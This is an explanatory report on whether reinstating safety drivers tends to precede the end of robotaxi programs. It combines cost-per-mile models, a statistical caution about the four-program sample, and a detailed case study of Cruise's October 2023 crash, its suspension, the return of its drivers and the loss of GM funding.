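# Why reinstating safety drivers has often preceded the end of robotaxi programs

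## What safety drivers do and what it means to put them back

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. A computer steers and brakes using data from cameras and other sensors, and the rider books through an app and pays a fare. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and provided more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

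Companies that develop robotaxis start with a safety driver at the wheel, who is paid to watch the automated system and can take control. Job titles vary. Uber called them mission specialists, Motional calls them vehicle operators, and *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), from the engineering body SAE International, uses the term "in-vehicle fallback test drivers". Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi unit, described the task as being there "to monitor and take over if needed". Most of the work is paying attention, which is hard to keep up through a shift in which the car usually needs no help. After one of its test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber gave its operators new courses on distracted driving and put equipment in the cars to monitor them, according to *Uber's self-driving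 cars to return to public roads following Arizona fatality* (Billington, 2018).

Supervised operation is driving with a safety driver aboard. Driverless operation is driving on public roads with no one in the vehicle responsible for taking control, even if there are passengers. In this report, removal means the decision to go from supervised to driverless operation, whether for a whole fleet or only on some roads or at some hours. The business depends on removal because a company with a safety driver in every car has the labour costs of an ordinary taxi firm and must also pay for sensors and engineers.

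### From supervised to driverless

California's rules require a company to test with a safety driver, then test without a driver, and only then apply to deploy commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each testing phase takes at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles, and the company must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. A robotaxi service must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which did not change, according to *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington.

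Fifty thousand miles is a low minimum. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, so it covers that distance in about two hours. The state reviews the safety case and grants the permit, but it relies a good deal on the company's judgment about when a car is ready.

Nuro, a Californian developer, went from testing with safety drivers to testing without them in about a year. Its software drives the Lucid Gravity cars that Uber plans to offer in the San Francisco Bay Area. Nuro began testing them there and in Houston in December 2025, always with an operator in the driver's seat, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026). From April 2026 Uber employees could order rides, still with safety drivers. In May the state gave Nuro a permit to test without them, which Electrek reported was limited to two counties and speeds up to 45 miles per hour. Nuro also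 ran the cars driverless on a closed course in Las Vegas, where it staged encounters with pedestrians and with drivers who ignored the right of way. It started driverless testing on public streets in late November, according to *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Employees will ride first, and the companies plan to admit paying customers in early 2027. The safety drivers were removed through a series of small permissions, and Nuro or the state could withdraw any one of those permissions without affecting the others.

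### Who stays when the driver leaves

Robotaxis with no one in the driver's seat still rely on people. The best known are remote assistance staff, who advise or direct a car from elsewhere when it is stuck or its software has low confidence in its plan. For example, a car that encounters an unusual road closure slows or stops and sends a request. A staff member looks through the car's cameras and either approves the software's proposed plan or suggests another path. The software follows the suggestion only if the car's own sensors show that the way is clear.

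In early 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about this work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered that its specialists give information and advice but cannot drive the truck. Most of the others described the same arrangement. The exception was Tesla, whose staff may take direct control of a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. It is hard to tell from this ratio how much the cars rely on them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, records that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff step in. The same investigation cast some doubt on the companies' assurance that the software ignores bad advice. Federal crash investigators had found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after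 a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

Whatever the ratio, remote assistance cannot replace a safety driver, who watches all the time and can brake at once. A remote assistant responds when the car sends a request, and Waymo said in its letter to the senator that these requests are not meant to help a car avoid a collision. Once the safety driver is removed, nobody can stop the car in the second before a crash.

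Driverless services still need people in other jobs. Motional sends field staff to a car that remote advice cannot free. Waymo has a team that deals with collisions, police and towing, and its local contractors employ mechanics, electricians, people who prepare the cars for the next passengers, and professional drivers who validate the technology. So a company can run supervised cars in a new city while its cars run driverless in older ones. This is ordinary expansion, because the company has not put drivers back into a service that had run without them.

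### Four events that people confuse

Reinstatement means putting safety drivers back into operations that had run without them. Cruise did this in 2024, when it began supervised driving in Phoenix after its fleet had covered more than five million driverless miles.

Adding a second operator is different from reinstating a safety driver. When Uber's self-driving unit, Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), returned to public roads in December 2018, each car carried two mission specialists. Its cars had also carried an operator before the crash, so Uber had no driverless service to reverse.

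In a full pause, the service stops altogether. Motional paused its commercial work in 2024, announcing that it was "de-emphasizing near-term commercial deployments" and cutting staff in the same statement that reported $475 million of new money from Hyundai (Motional, 2024). A pause can also come before reinstatement. Cruise had given driverless rides in four cities before it stopped in October 2023, according to Future Transport-News' *Cruise resumes manual driving operations in Phoenix*, and it brought safety drivers back to its idle fleet the following spring. Their return was a step back from the driverless service of the previous autumn but progress from the pause, and Cruise presented it as a stage on the way back to driverless service.

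The last event is the end of a program, through closure, sale or loss of funding. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid's robotaxis will debut in the Bay Area in 2026* dates the sale of Uber's self-driving team to 2020, two years after the second operators arrived.

Stepping back means any move to a more cautious mode, including reinstating safety drivers, adding a second operator, withdrawing from some roads or pausing entirely. Waymo, for instance, stopped using freeways in May 2026 after its cars had problems in construction zones. By the end of July, it was about to return with new software (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). Regulators can also force a company to step back. California suspended Cruise's permit before Cruise halted its cars across the country, and under the 2026 rules the state can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or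 weather conditions. When a regulator gives the order, the timing shows little about how willing the company was.

### The claim and its three questions

Telling a single story about the companies that failed mixes up three questions that can have different answers. In that story, a company takes its safety drivers out, something goes wrong, the drivers return, the savings vanish, and the owner gives up, and then other managers see this and hesitate to put drivers back when they should.

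1. *Does the return of drivers help cause the end?* Drivers' wages raise the cost of every paid mile, a mile driven with a paying rider on board. But an owner deciding whether to go on looks at the program loss, meaning the unit's yearly spending minus its revenue, and most of that spending is engineering. If wages are a small part of the loss, the return of drivers would have to do its damage some other way, through lost revenue or through an owner who stops believing in the product.

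2. *Does cost make operators slow to step back?* The relevant sum here is the reversal cost: everything an operator loses by stepping back, which includes wages, revenue, permits, investor confidence and reputation. Good evidence would be a hazard that managers knew about and cars that kept running anyway, together with some sign that money was the reason.

3. *Does that slowness distort the first decision to remove drivers?* A manager who knows that going back will be painful has reason to wait for more proof before removal. A manager under pressure to show progress may instead remove drivers early, on the theory that they can always return, and then find that they can't, or not cheaply.

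Answering "no" to one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, putting drivers back might not affect a program's chances of survival, but managers might still fear it enough to delay doing it.

### Four programs, and the trouble with choosing them

The programs that come up most often here are Cruise, Uber ATG, Argo AI and Motional. Ford and Volkswagen backed Argo AI. Hyundai and the car-parts supplier Aptiv formed Motional in 2020.

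| Program | Had it run without a driver? | Did it put drivers back? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Yes, with riders | Yes | Owner stopped funding it |
| Uber ATG | No | No, added a second operator | Sold |
| Argo AI | Yes | No | Closed |
| Motional | In tests, before its pause | No | Paused, reopened, now driverless |

Only Cruise matches the story. "Often" is a generous word for one program in four.

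Motional hardly belongs on a list of programs that ended, although anyone compiling this table in the summer of 2024 would probably have included it. It put driverless vehicles on public roads in 2021 (Tech Brew, 2026), but the commercial service it paused in 2024 had always had operators in the vehicles. The service returned in March 2026 with an operator at the wheel (The Next Web, *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas*, 2026) and went driverless on Uber's app on 2 December 2026 (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026).

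People remember these four programs because they ended or seemed to, a deeper problem that sorting them more carefully would not fix. A list of ended programs can show how many had put drivers back. Testing the claim requires knowing how many programs that put drivers back later ended and how many did not.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart these are. Write E for the end of a program and R for the return of its drivers. The quantity of interest is how many times likelier an end is with R than without it, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability around, gives

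P(E | R) / P(E | not R) = [P(R | E) / P(not R | E)] × [P(not R) / P(R)].

The first bracket is 1/2, because one of the three programs on the list of endings had put drivers back and two had not. The second bracket depends on how common reinstatement is among all robotaxi programs, including the survivors, which the list doesn't show. If a third of all programs have put drivers back at some time, the second bracket is 2, the product is 1, and reinstatement makes no difference to a program's chances. If the share is one in ten, the product is 4.5 and reinstatement looks dangerous. If it is one in two, the product is 0.5 and reinstatement looks protective.

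The first bracket is also uncertain. Uber ATG never ran its cars without safety drivers, so it could not have reinstated them, and there is a fair case for leaving it out. Excluding it doubles every figure above.

Even a full count of programs would show only a correlation between reinstating safety drivers and shutting down. Within a few months, a serious crash can bring in the regulator, halt the fleet, put drivers back in the cars and frighten the owner. According to Fortune (2024), regulators alleged that Cruise had withheld important details of such an incident. An allegation like that can lose a company its permits and its backers' trust, with or without safety drivers in its cars. The drivers' return would then precede the program's end without contributing to it. Determining whether it did contribute would require evidence from programs that reinstated drivers and continued, and,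 for those that ended, a record of what the owner was paying for at the time.

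## What a paid driver adds to the cost of a ride

Safety drivers are paid by the hour, so what they add to the cost of a ride depends on how many paid miles the car covers in that hour. Suppose a driver earns $25 an hour. Payroll taxes, insurance, paid leave and other benefits add perhaps another 30%, bringing the employer's cost to $32.50 an hour. A car in city traffic averages about 12 miles an hour, so the driver costs $2.71 per mile. Riders pay for only some of those miles, because the car also drives while it waits for a request or heads to a pickup. If 55% of the miles are paid, the car covers 6.6 paid miles an hour, and the driver adds $4.92 to the cost of each.

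As a formula:

added cost per paid mile = n × w × (1 + b) / (v × u)

Here n is the number of safety drivers per car, w the hourly wage, b the on-costs as a share of wages, v the average speed in miles per hour, and u the share of miles with a paying rider. Two safety drivers, the number Uber ATG used after its 2018 crash, add $9.85 per paid mile. The same formula covers remote assistance. One remote worker for 20 cars makes n equal to 0.05 and adds about $0.25 per paid mile, so a company saves $4.67 per paid mile by replacing one safety driver per car with remote assistance at that ratio.

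### Wages, speeds and empty miles

The $25 wage is at the bottom of what employers now offer. Transdev, a transport contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, advertised for "autonomous specialists" in June 2026 at $29 to $35 an hour in San Francisco and $26 to $32 in other Californian adverts, according to ZipRecruiter's *Transdev Pay Weekly Jobs in California*. Another advert for the same job, Transdev North America's *L2*, offers $25 to $28. A San Francisco post in Trucking People's *Autonomous Vehicle tester (Field Data Collection)* pays $29 plus shift bonuses. Tesla's *AI Safety Operator*, a Chicago advert, adds 10% to 15% for afternoon and night shifts. A taxi service can hardly avoid those shifts. Transdev's specialists also drive for only six to eight hours a day. If an employer pays for eight hours and gets seven on the road, each hour of driving costs a seventh more than the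 hourly wage.

On-costs of 30% look low as well. American private employers paid an average of $32.82 an hour in wages and $14.07 in benefits in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Benefits were 30% of total compensation but 43% of wages, and the formula should use the percentage of wages. Transdev's package, with a minimum of one week of vacation and five sick days, may well cost less than the average, but a contractor also adds its own margin to the bill.

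The speed is harder to estimate. *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a transport-planning paper, uses 12 miles per hour for taxis. Waymo's 3,000 cars drive four million miles a week, or about 190 miles per car per day. That also works out to about 12 miles per hour if each car is on the road for 16 hours a day, though the 16 hours are a guess.

California's Public Utilities Commission requires robotaxi companies to report separately the miles they drive while waiting for a request, going to the pickup, and carrying the rider. The first two categories are empty miles. *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) explains that the companies black out much of what they file, but the monthly totals remain readable. According to MBI Deep Dives' *Waymo's Surge*, those totals show that Waymo's empty miles fell from 51.5% of all its miles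 in January 2024 to 44.3% in September 2025.

| Inputs, all at 12 mph | One safety driver, per paid mile | Two safety drivers |
|---|---|---|
| $25 wage, 30% on-costs, 55% paid miles | $4.92 | $9.85 |
| $25 wage, 43% on-costs, 55.7% paid miles | $5.35 | $10.70 |
| $32 wage (middle of the San Francisco range), 43%, 55.7% | $6.85 | $13.69 |
| $32 wage, 43%, 48.5% paid miles (Waymo in January 2024) | $7.86 | $15.73 |

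An ordinary ride-hail trip costs the passenger less than any of these. *Like Uber or Like Buses?* (2026) reports average Uber fares to Los Angeles airport of $1.92 to $3.90 a mile, including $50 for a 16.6-mile trip from one part of the city. A researcher quoted in CoMotion's *If Robotaxis Get This Cheap, Why Own a Car?* puts Uber's standard service at $2 to $3 a mile. A robotaxi company could charge $4.50 a mile, 50% more than a $3 Uber, and still not cover the safety driver's wages, let alone the cost of the car.

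Uber can put a human driver in every car at that price because its drivers bring their own cars and get no benefits package, and many of them earn less than safety drivers. *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design* starts from a median taxi wage of $16.67 an hour, a little over half the San Francisco rate for safety drivers, and calculates a cost of $1.39 per mile driven. Both the driver and the car cost more in a supervised robotaxi.

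### Published cost models

People were arguing about how much a robotaxi company saves by removing the driver well before there was much service to measure. In 2019 General Motors, Cruise's owner, put ride-hailing at around $3 a mile and said the cost would fall to around $1 without a driver, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019). GM's theory was that everyone would travel by robotaxi at that price.

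Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez, whose work at MIT later appeared as *Autonomous taxis & public health* (2020), thought the carmakers had left things out. They used real data on taxi companies and vehicle ownership to estimate what would happen if robotaxis entered the existing market. They assumed that a robotaxi would be in use 52% of the time, roughly as taxis are, and that the company would still pay for licences, insurance, cleaning and people to oversee the cars remotely. They allowed $211,662 a year for that oversight, or about $24 an hour to staff one position around the clock. They estimated that a robotaxi would cost between $1.58 and $6.01 a mile, against 72 cents for a private car, as The Drive reported. In San Francisco, they estimated that it would cost three times as much per mile as owning an older car.

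Taxis are a more relevant comparison than private cars for a company deciding whether it can afford safety drivers, although private cars were a fair comparison for GM's promise to replace them. Nunes (2021) put a robotaxi at $1.42 to $2.24 a mile, a conventional taxi at $3.55 and a private car at $0.95. A robotaxi company competing with taxis would therefore have $1.31 to $2.13 a mile to keep or pass on to riders, or about $2 using GM's figures. One safety driver costs more than twice that per paid mile, even with the cheapest inputs in the table.

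*Regulating TNCs* (2019) estimated that a robotaxi with a safety driver cost more than twice as much as a ride-hail car. It gave the example of Drive.ai, a start-up that charged $14,000 a month for each vehicle, or $168,000 a year, when a ride-hail driver with a car cost about $55,000 a year. According to the paper, a service at that price was unlikely to be viable outside a few subsidised markets.

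In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) built a cost model from the individual jobs involved, drawing on observations of services already in operation and interviews with 27 experts. They found that labour remained a significant cost without anyone at the wheel, but that robotaxis were still cheaper to operate than taxis. If robotaxis replaced taxis, the number of frontline jobs would fall by 57% to 76%. Whether robotaxis could compete depended most on how much of the day they were in use and how far they drove in a year.

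These models' estimates of how cheap a driverless ride can be differ from GM's. In all of the models, a company charging anything close to a taxi fare could not cover the cost of a safety driver.

### Why a bigger fleet does not help

A robotaxi company that loses money at first, as most start-ups do, can reasonably hope to grow out of its losses once its cars are driverless, because much of its spending, including engineers' pay, does not depend on how many cars it runs. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) also points to high fixed costs for vehicles and digital infrastructure.

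Putting safety drivers in a fleet of 400 cars running 16 hours a day takes about 2.3 million driver hours a year. That would cost roughly $76 million at $32.50 an hour, or $107 million at the San Francisco rate with full on-costs. For a fleet of 3,000, the size of Waymo's in February 2026, it would cost about $570 million at the lower rate.

Whether growth helps depends on what each extra car brings in:

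program loss = F − N × m

A driverless car running 16 hours a day covers about 38,500 paid miles a year. At a fare of $3 per paid mile, and with GM's generous estimate of $1 per mile for everything except the driver, it earns $77,000 a year after its own running costs. If the company also spends $500 million a year regardless of fleet size, it breaks even at around 6,500 cars. A safety driver adds $4.92 per paid mile, so the same car loses about $113,000 a year. No fleet of supervised cars is large enough to break even, because each added car increases the program's annual loss, by $45 million for 400 cars and $450 million for 4,000.

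Growth helps a little by reducing empty miles. The improvement in Waymo's paid share between January 2024 and September 2025 would cut the cost of a San Francisco safety driver from $7.86 to $6.85 per paid mile. But even with a rider aboard for every mile, the driver would still cost $2.71 per mile using the lowest-cost inputs, which is most of a $3 fare. To bring the driver's cost down to $2 per paid mile without improving the paid share, the cars would have to average nearly 30 miles per hour.

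Putting safety drivers back in only one car out of five would add an average of $0.98 per paid mile across the fleet, which on GM's numbers would still leave the company a dollar per paid mile. A company confident that it can tell which roads or hours are dangerous could therefore afford to put drivers back for those alone.

### The people who stay on the payroll

Driverless cars are cheaper to staff than cars with safety drivers because a remote worker who has finished with one car can take a request from any other. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a mathematical study of staffing, calculated how many remote workers a city's driverless taxis would need, using New York taxi mileage and Cruise's 2018 reports of how often its software had handed over control. It compared the result with the one person per car that taxis and supervised robotaxis need.

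At Waymo's ratio of one remote assistant for every 43 cars, the formula gives 11 cents per paid mile. This is a bit too low, because assistants are on duty around the clock and the cars are not. Keeping 70 assistants on duty at all times takes 11,760 hours of work a week, during which the fleet covers four million miles. At $32.50 an hour, that is about 10 cents a mile, or 17 cents per paid mile. The true figure is probably lower than this, because about half of the assistants are in the Philippines, where wages are lower.

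A company has to employ more people than it has on duty at any one time. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts three or four days a week, so keeping one seat filled day and night takes four people. On that schedule, Waymo would need 280 people to keep 70 on duty.

These figures are outside estimates. In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo treated its official ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, and 43 is the fleet, including parked cars, divided by the number of people on duty. The other companies gave no ratio. May Mobility, which runs small driverless shuttle and taxi services, wrote only that it employs "a relatively small number". No company told Senator Markey's office how often its staff step in, so outsiders also cannot work out how many cars one person could safely handle.

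Kaplan and colleagues found that robotaxi costs depend heavily on the number of vehicles per worker. Going from 43 cars per worker to 20 adds about 13 cents per paid mile, while going from two to one adds $2.46. Staffing can also limit revenue. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told a senator that it monitors its remote staff's workload and will make fewer cars available if they have too much to do.

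Remote assistants are only part of the cost that remains once the driver is gone. Gig workers have reported earning as much as $24 for closing a door that a rider left open on a Waymo and up to $80 for towing one, according to Fortune (2026). Waymo called the door problem "not too common". A safety driver would close the door at no extra cost, so reinstatement saves a company some of these expenses. The duties of Transdev's specialists already include both supervising automated cars and driving out in an ordinary car to rescue driverless ones.

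### Profit per car in China

Pony.ai, a Chinese developer, has published the clearest figures for what a driverless car earns. It claims to break even on unit economics, meaning that each car's revenue covers the cost of running it. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Gen-7 Robotaxi Achieves Major Profitability Milestone, Targets Tripling Fleet Next Year* reports that the company first made this claim for Guangzhou, two weeks after its newest model began commercial service there. Each car was completing 23 orders and bringing in 299 yuan a day. In February 2026 the company reported the same for Shenzhen in *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*, with 23 orders and 338 yuan a day.

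Pony.ai's figures cover only two weeks in one city and a month in another, and the company chose those periods, but they give some idea of robotaxi fares. In Shenzhen, it took in about 15 yuan (roughly $2) per order. Each car brought in 338 yuan a day, which over 16 hours is about 21 yuan ($3) an hour. A safety driver paid that much would use up all of the car's revenue, leaving nothing for electricity, cleaning or the car itself. Lower Chinese wages therefore don't make a supervised service profitable, because Chinese fares are lower too.

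Baidu, the Chinese search company, runs a larger service called Apollo Go. It announced more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, according to EVMagz. That is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether each car pays for itself.

A robotaxi program can break even on each car and still be far from profitable. Caixin's *Pony AI Achieves Per-Vehicle Profit Milestone in Two Cities* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies are still losing money at the corporate level. Pony.ai lost $61.6 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42.1 million a year earlier, while its research and development spending rose by 79.6%, according to Briefly's *Is There a Path for Pony AI to Achieve Profitability?*. AutoTechInsight (2026) reported that by the second quarter of 2026 the company's robotaxi revenue had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $12.1 million, with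 1,975 cars in the fleet. That revenue was about a fifth of the company's loss in the third quarter of 2025.

### Costs outside the formula

A company that reinstates safety drivers first has to find and train them. Four hundred cars running 16 hours a day would need about 1,170 full-time drivers, assuming each works 2,000 hours a year. Motional trains its remote agents for about 60 days. If training safety drivers took as long, the company would pay each one around $11,000 before they started work, or about $13 million in total. A company that had kept its old test drivers on in other jobs would pay much less.

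Test drivers also get hurt, though their injuries probably cost the company little. Richman (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that Waymo and Zoox test drivers suffered at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025, mostly whiplash and sprains from sudden braking and swerving. One driver was off work for 175 days after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path. Transdev alone reported 11 injuries in 2025, according to Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to tens of millions of miles driven with human operators, and Zoox called the injuries minimal compared with the miles driven. Twenty-five weeks of full-time pay at $32 an hour is $32,000, so a dozen absences that long would come to less than $400,000 in wages, plus medical bills.

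Under the earlier assumptions, a company gives up about $211 a day for each driverless car it parks, which for 400 cars comes to $84,000 a day, or $31 million a year. Running the cars with safety drivers would be worse, because each car would lose about $309 a day. A company that has paused its service therefore has no reason to bring drivers back for the fares. It brings them back to test software, collect data or satisfy a regulator, so their wages are better understood as an engineering expense than as the cost of a taxi ride.

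Delay is the hardest cost to measure and possibly the largest. If reinstating safety drivers delays 1,000 new driverless cars by six months, the company forgoes about $39 million, again assuming GM's optimistic figure of $1 a mile. The company may also lose a city to a competitor, a loss that cost per mile doesn't include.

### What an owner is paying for

Cost models describe a service that already works. An owner with an unfinished one is deciding whether to keep paying for a chance at it. Ignoring interest, the owner should continue if

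p × V > C

where p is the probability that the program succeeds, V is what it would then be worth, and C is what the owner still has to spend. Say V is $30 billion and C is $5 billion. The owner should continue as long as p is above 16.7%. Three years of safety drivers for 400 cars add $228 million to C and raise the threshold to 17.4%. An owner who thought the chance was 20% would carry on. If a serious crash persuaded the same owner that the chance was really 15%, the program would end even if the safety drivers worked for free.

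With 3,000 cars, three years of drivers cost $1.7 billion, the threshold rises above 22%, and wages alone could lead a company to end a program it would otherwise continue. The claim that reinstating drivers ends programs by adding to payroll is therefore more plausible for a fleet the size of Waymo's today than for the small fleets that Cruise and its contemporaries ran. Cruise was losing billions of dollars a year, and $76 million for drivers would have been a few percent of that.

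None of the published models estimates p, which can rise or fall when drivers return. An owner may take reinstatement as proof that the software was never ready, or as a sign that managers have the problem under control. A growing loss doesn't necessarily deter investors either. Pony.ai raised more than $800 million in a Hong Kong share offering, to help pay for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, while its quarterly loss was rising by almost half.

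## Cruise: drivers return, losses fall and funding stops

Cruise, the only one of the four programs to reinstate its drivers, began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. The California DMV had allowed it to run 300 driverless cars there, but halved the number in August 2023 after one of them hit a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

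### Three weeks in October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who had walked into the crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, which braked hard, hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. The police put most of the blame on the Nissan's driver, who had fled.

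Most of what outsiders know about the next three weeks comes from an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people.

A safety driver could probably have prevented the dragging, if not the first impact, by keeping a foot on the brake. Remote assistance staff in Arizona had connected to the car, and one said they saw it already pulling over. Cruise told the DMV that the staff gave input only after the car had come to its final stop.

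By the next morning Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging. They planned to show regulators the full 45-second video and wait for questions, so nobody explained the dragging aloud. Bad internet connections disrupted the video in that day's meetings with the mayor's office and the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, and probably in the one with the DMV. Officials at those meetings did not ask the questions Cruise was waiting for. The city's fire, police and transport officials saw the video play properly that afternoon and immediately asked about the car's second movement. Cruise sent NHTSA the file the same day but did not upload it for the DMV until 13 October. By 16 October, DMV officials were accusing Cruise of never having shown them the full video. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone meant to mislead the regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them"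 attitude.

At a meeting of senior leaders at 12:40 pm on 3 October, the safety and engineering teams presented a chart of the car's movements and asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until they had a quick software fix. Kyle Vogt, the founder and chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the overall safety record of Cruise's cars. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", a situation too rare for the software to have learned.

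Their view has some merit. Every large fleet has rare faults that its engineers haven't yet fixed, and a company that stopped for each one would never run. This was also the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But the engineers had found a particular fault that they thought they could fix, and had asked whether the cars should carry passengers in the meantime. A good average record doesn't settle that question.

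Cruise (2023) later estimated that, before the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If Cruise had 400 cars on the road, each driving 190 miles a day as Waymo's do now, they would have covered 1.6 million miles in three weeks, with a 2% to 15% chance of another such crash. Those assumptions about fleet size and mileage are probably high. Using Cruise's actual record of one crash in about five million miles, the chance is 27%, though a single crash is too few to estimate a rate reliably. Vogt and West had none of these figures on 3 October.

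While its cars kept running, Cruise was trying to add more. The DMV's director was already due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss expanding the San Francisco fleet. On 23 October, a Cruise executive asked a political consultant to find out why the DMV had stopped communicating about the request. The consultant reported that the DMV was angry about the video and was considering revoking Cruise's permit.

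The suspension came the next day. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in force, so Cruise could have put drivers in its San Francisco cars the following morning and kept testing. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere, including in states whose regulators had not asked it to, saying it wanted to "rebuild public trust" (statement reprinted in Fortune, 2023).

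### What the record shows about money

Cruise scaled back its driverless operations only when the state forced it to, three weeks after its own engineers had raised the idea. Its leaders knew of the hazard and kept the cars running. It is much harder to establish whether they did so for financial reasons.

Fares are very unlikely to have been the reason. Under the previous section's assumptions, parking 400 driverless cars for three weeks would have cost about $1.8 million, an amount Cruise was losing every five hours. Vogt and West argued from the safety record, and the account of the 12:40 meeting does not mention wages, revenue or investors.

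The wider losses from a reversal are a better candidate explanation. Cruise stood to lose its expansion in San Francisco and its reputation, and its executives expressed worries about both in writing. One wrote on the night of the crash that the company was "under siege" from the press. Before a meeting with NHTSA, staff drafted a complaint that a federal investigation would harm the reputation of a young industry. On the morning of the suspension, Vogt phoned the DMV's director, in what he called a "Hail Mary", to ask whether anything could prevent it. This evidence concerns what Cruise told people about the crash and how it tried to keep its permit. The same worries could naturally have influenced the decision about the fleet, but nobody has produced a document showing that they did.

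The investigation was unlikely to show whether anyone at GM worried about the cost of a grounding. Cruise and GM hired Quinn Emanuel to examine disclosure to regulators, and the firm expressly left the safety of the cars and of Cruise's operations to engineers. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported none of GM's, and almost nothing of what passed between the two companies. In the one relevant episode involving GM, the company pressed Cruise in early November to mention the dragging in a written report to NHTSA after two earlier reports had left it out, so on that occasion GM urged more caution than Cruise wanted.

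Fortune (2024) reported that the suspension came on the day GM announced its third-quarter results, so GM had reason to dislike the timing. But GM's embarrassment over the suspension doesn't explain a decision made three weeks earlier.

The speed of Cruise's later retreat fits fairly well with the idea that a company is slower to reverse course when it has more to lose by doing so. Before the suspension on 24 October, grounding the fleet would have put the expansion at risk and conceded that the cars had a problem. After it, Cruise had already lost most of what it was protecting and had comparatively little left to lose by stopping in the other cities, which it did in two days. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that Cruise's leaders learned from the suspension how serious things were.

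### Back to the driver's seat

After Cruise stopped running driverless cars, it told NHTSA in October that it would keep operating its supervised cars, and it installed the software fix in them. In mid-November it paused its supervised and manually driven cars too, about 70 in all, although no regulator had required this and all of them already had people at the wheel. Vogt resigned soon afterwards. In December Cruise cut 24% of its staff, and nine senior executives lost their jobs.

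| Date | On public roads | In the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| To 26 October 2023 | Driverless service in several cities | Nobody |
| To mid-November 2023 | About 70 supervised and manual cars | Safety driver |
| To April 2024 | None | – |
| From April 2024 | Manual driving in Phoenix, then Dallas and Houston | Driver, with the automated system off |
| From May 2024 | Supervised driving in Phoenix, then Dallas and Houston | Safety driver |
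| October 2024 | Some tests in Houston | Nobody; safety driver in the passenger seat |
| 10 December 2024 | GM ends robotaxi funding | |

Cruise had already run driverless cars in Phoenix, but it began its relaunch there in April 2024 with people driving and the automation switched off. They mapped stop signs, speed limits and lane markings. Cruise also used the drivers as a benchmark for how well its software perceived the road and predicted what others would do, according to Cruise (2024). Safety drivers returned on 13 May, when Cruise resumed supervised automated driving. It planned to expand this from Phoenix to six neighbouring towns, including Scottsdale and Tempe, as the cars met safety benchmarks it had set in advance.

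By October, some of the Houston cars had an empty driver's seat. GM called this "limited driverless testing" in a quarterly filing, but a Cruise spokesperson said the safety driver had only moved to the passenger side and could still stop the car at any time (Mathews, 2024, *GM's Cruise has removed humans from the driver's seat*). The cars were still supervised, and Cruise never got beyond this stage.

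Nor did it reopen to paying riders, so in 2024 there was no fare for the drivers' wages to eat into.

### Cruise's accounts

GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since buying it in 2016, according to *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* (Mathews, 2024). The segment accounts in the notes to GM's 2024 annual report show Cruise's results for the last three years.

| Millions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
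|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 102 | 102 | 257 |
| Expenses | 3,049 | 3,275 | 3,065 |
| Loss including special charges | 2,947 | 3,173 | 2,808 |
| Special charges | 1,057 | 478 | 1,107 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,890 | 2,695 | 1,701 |
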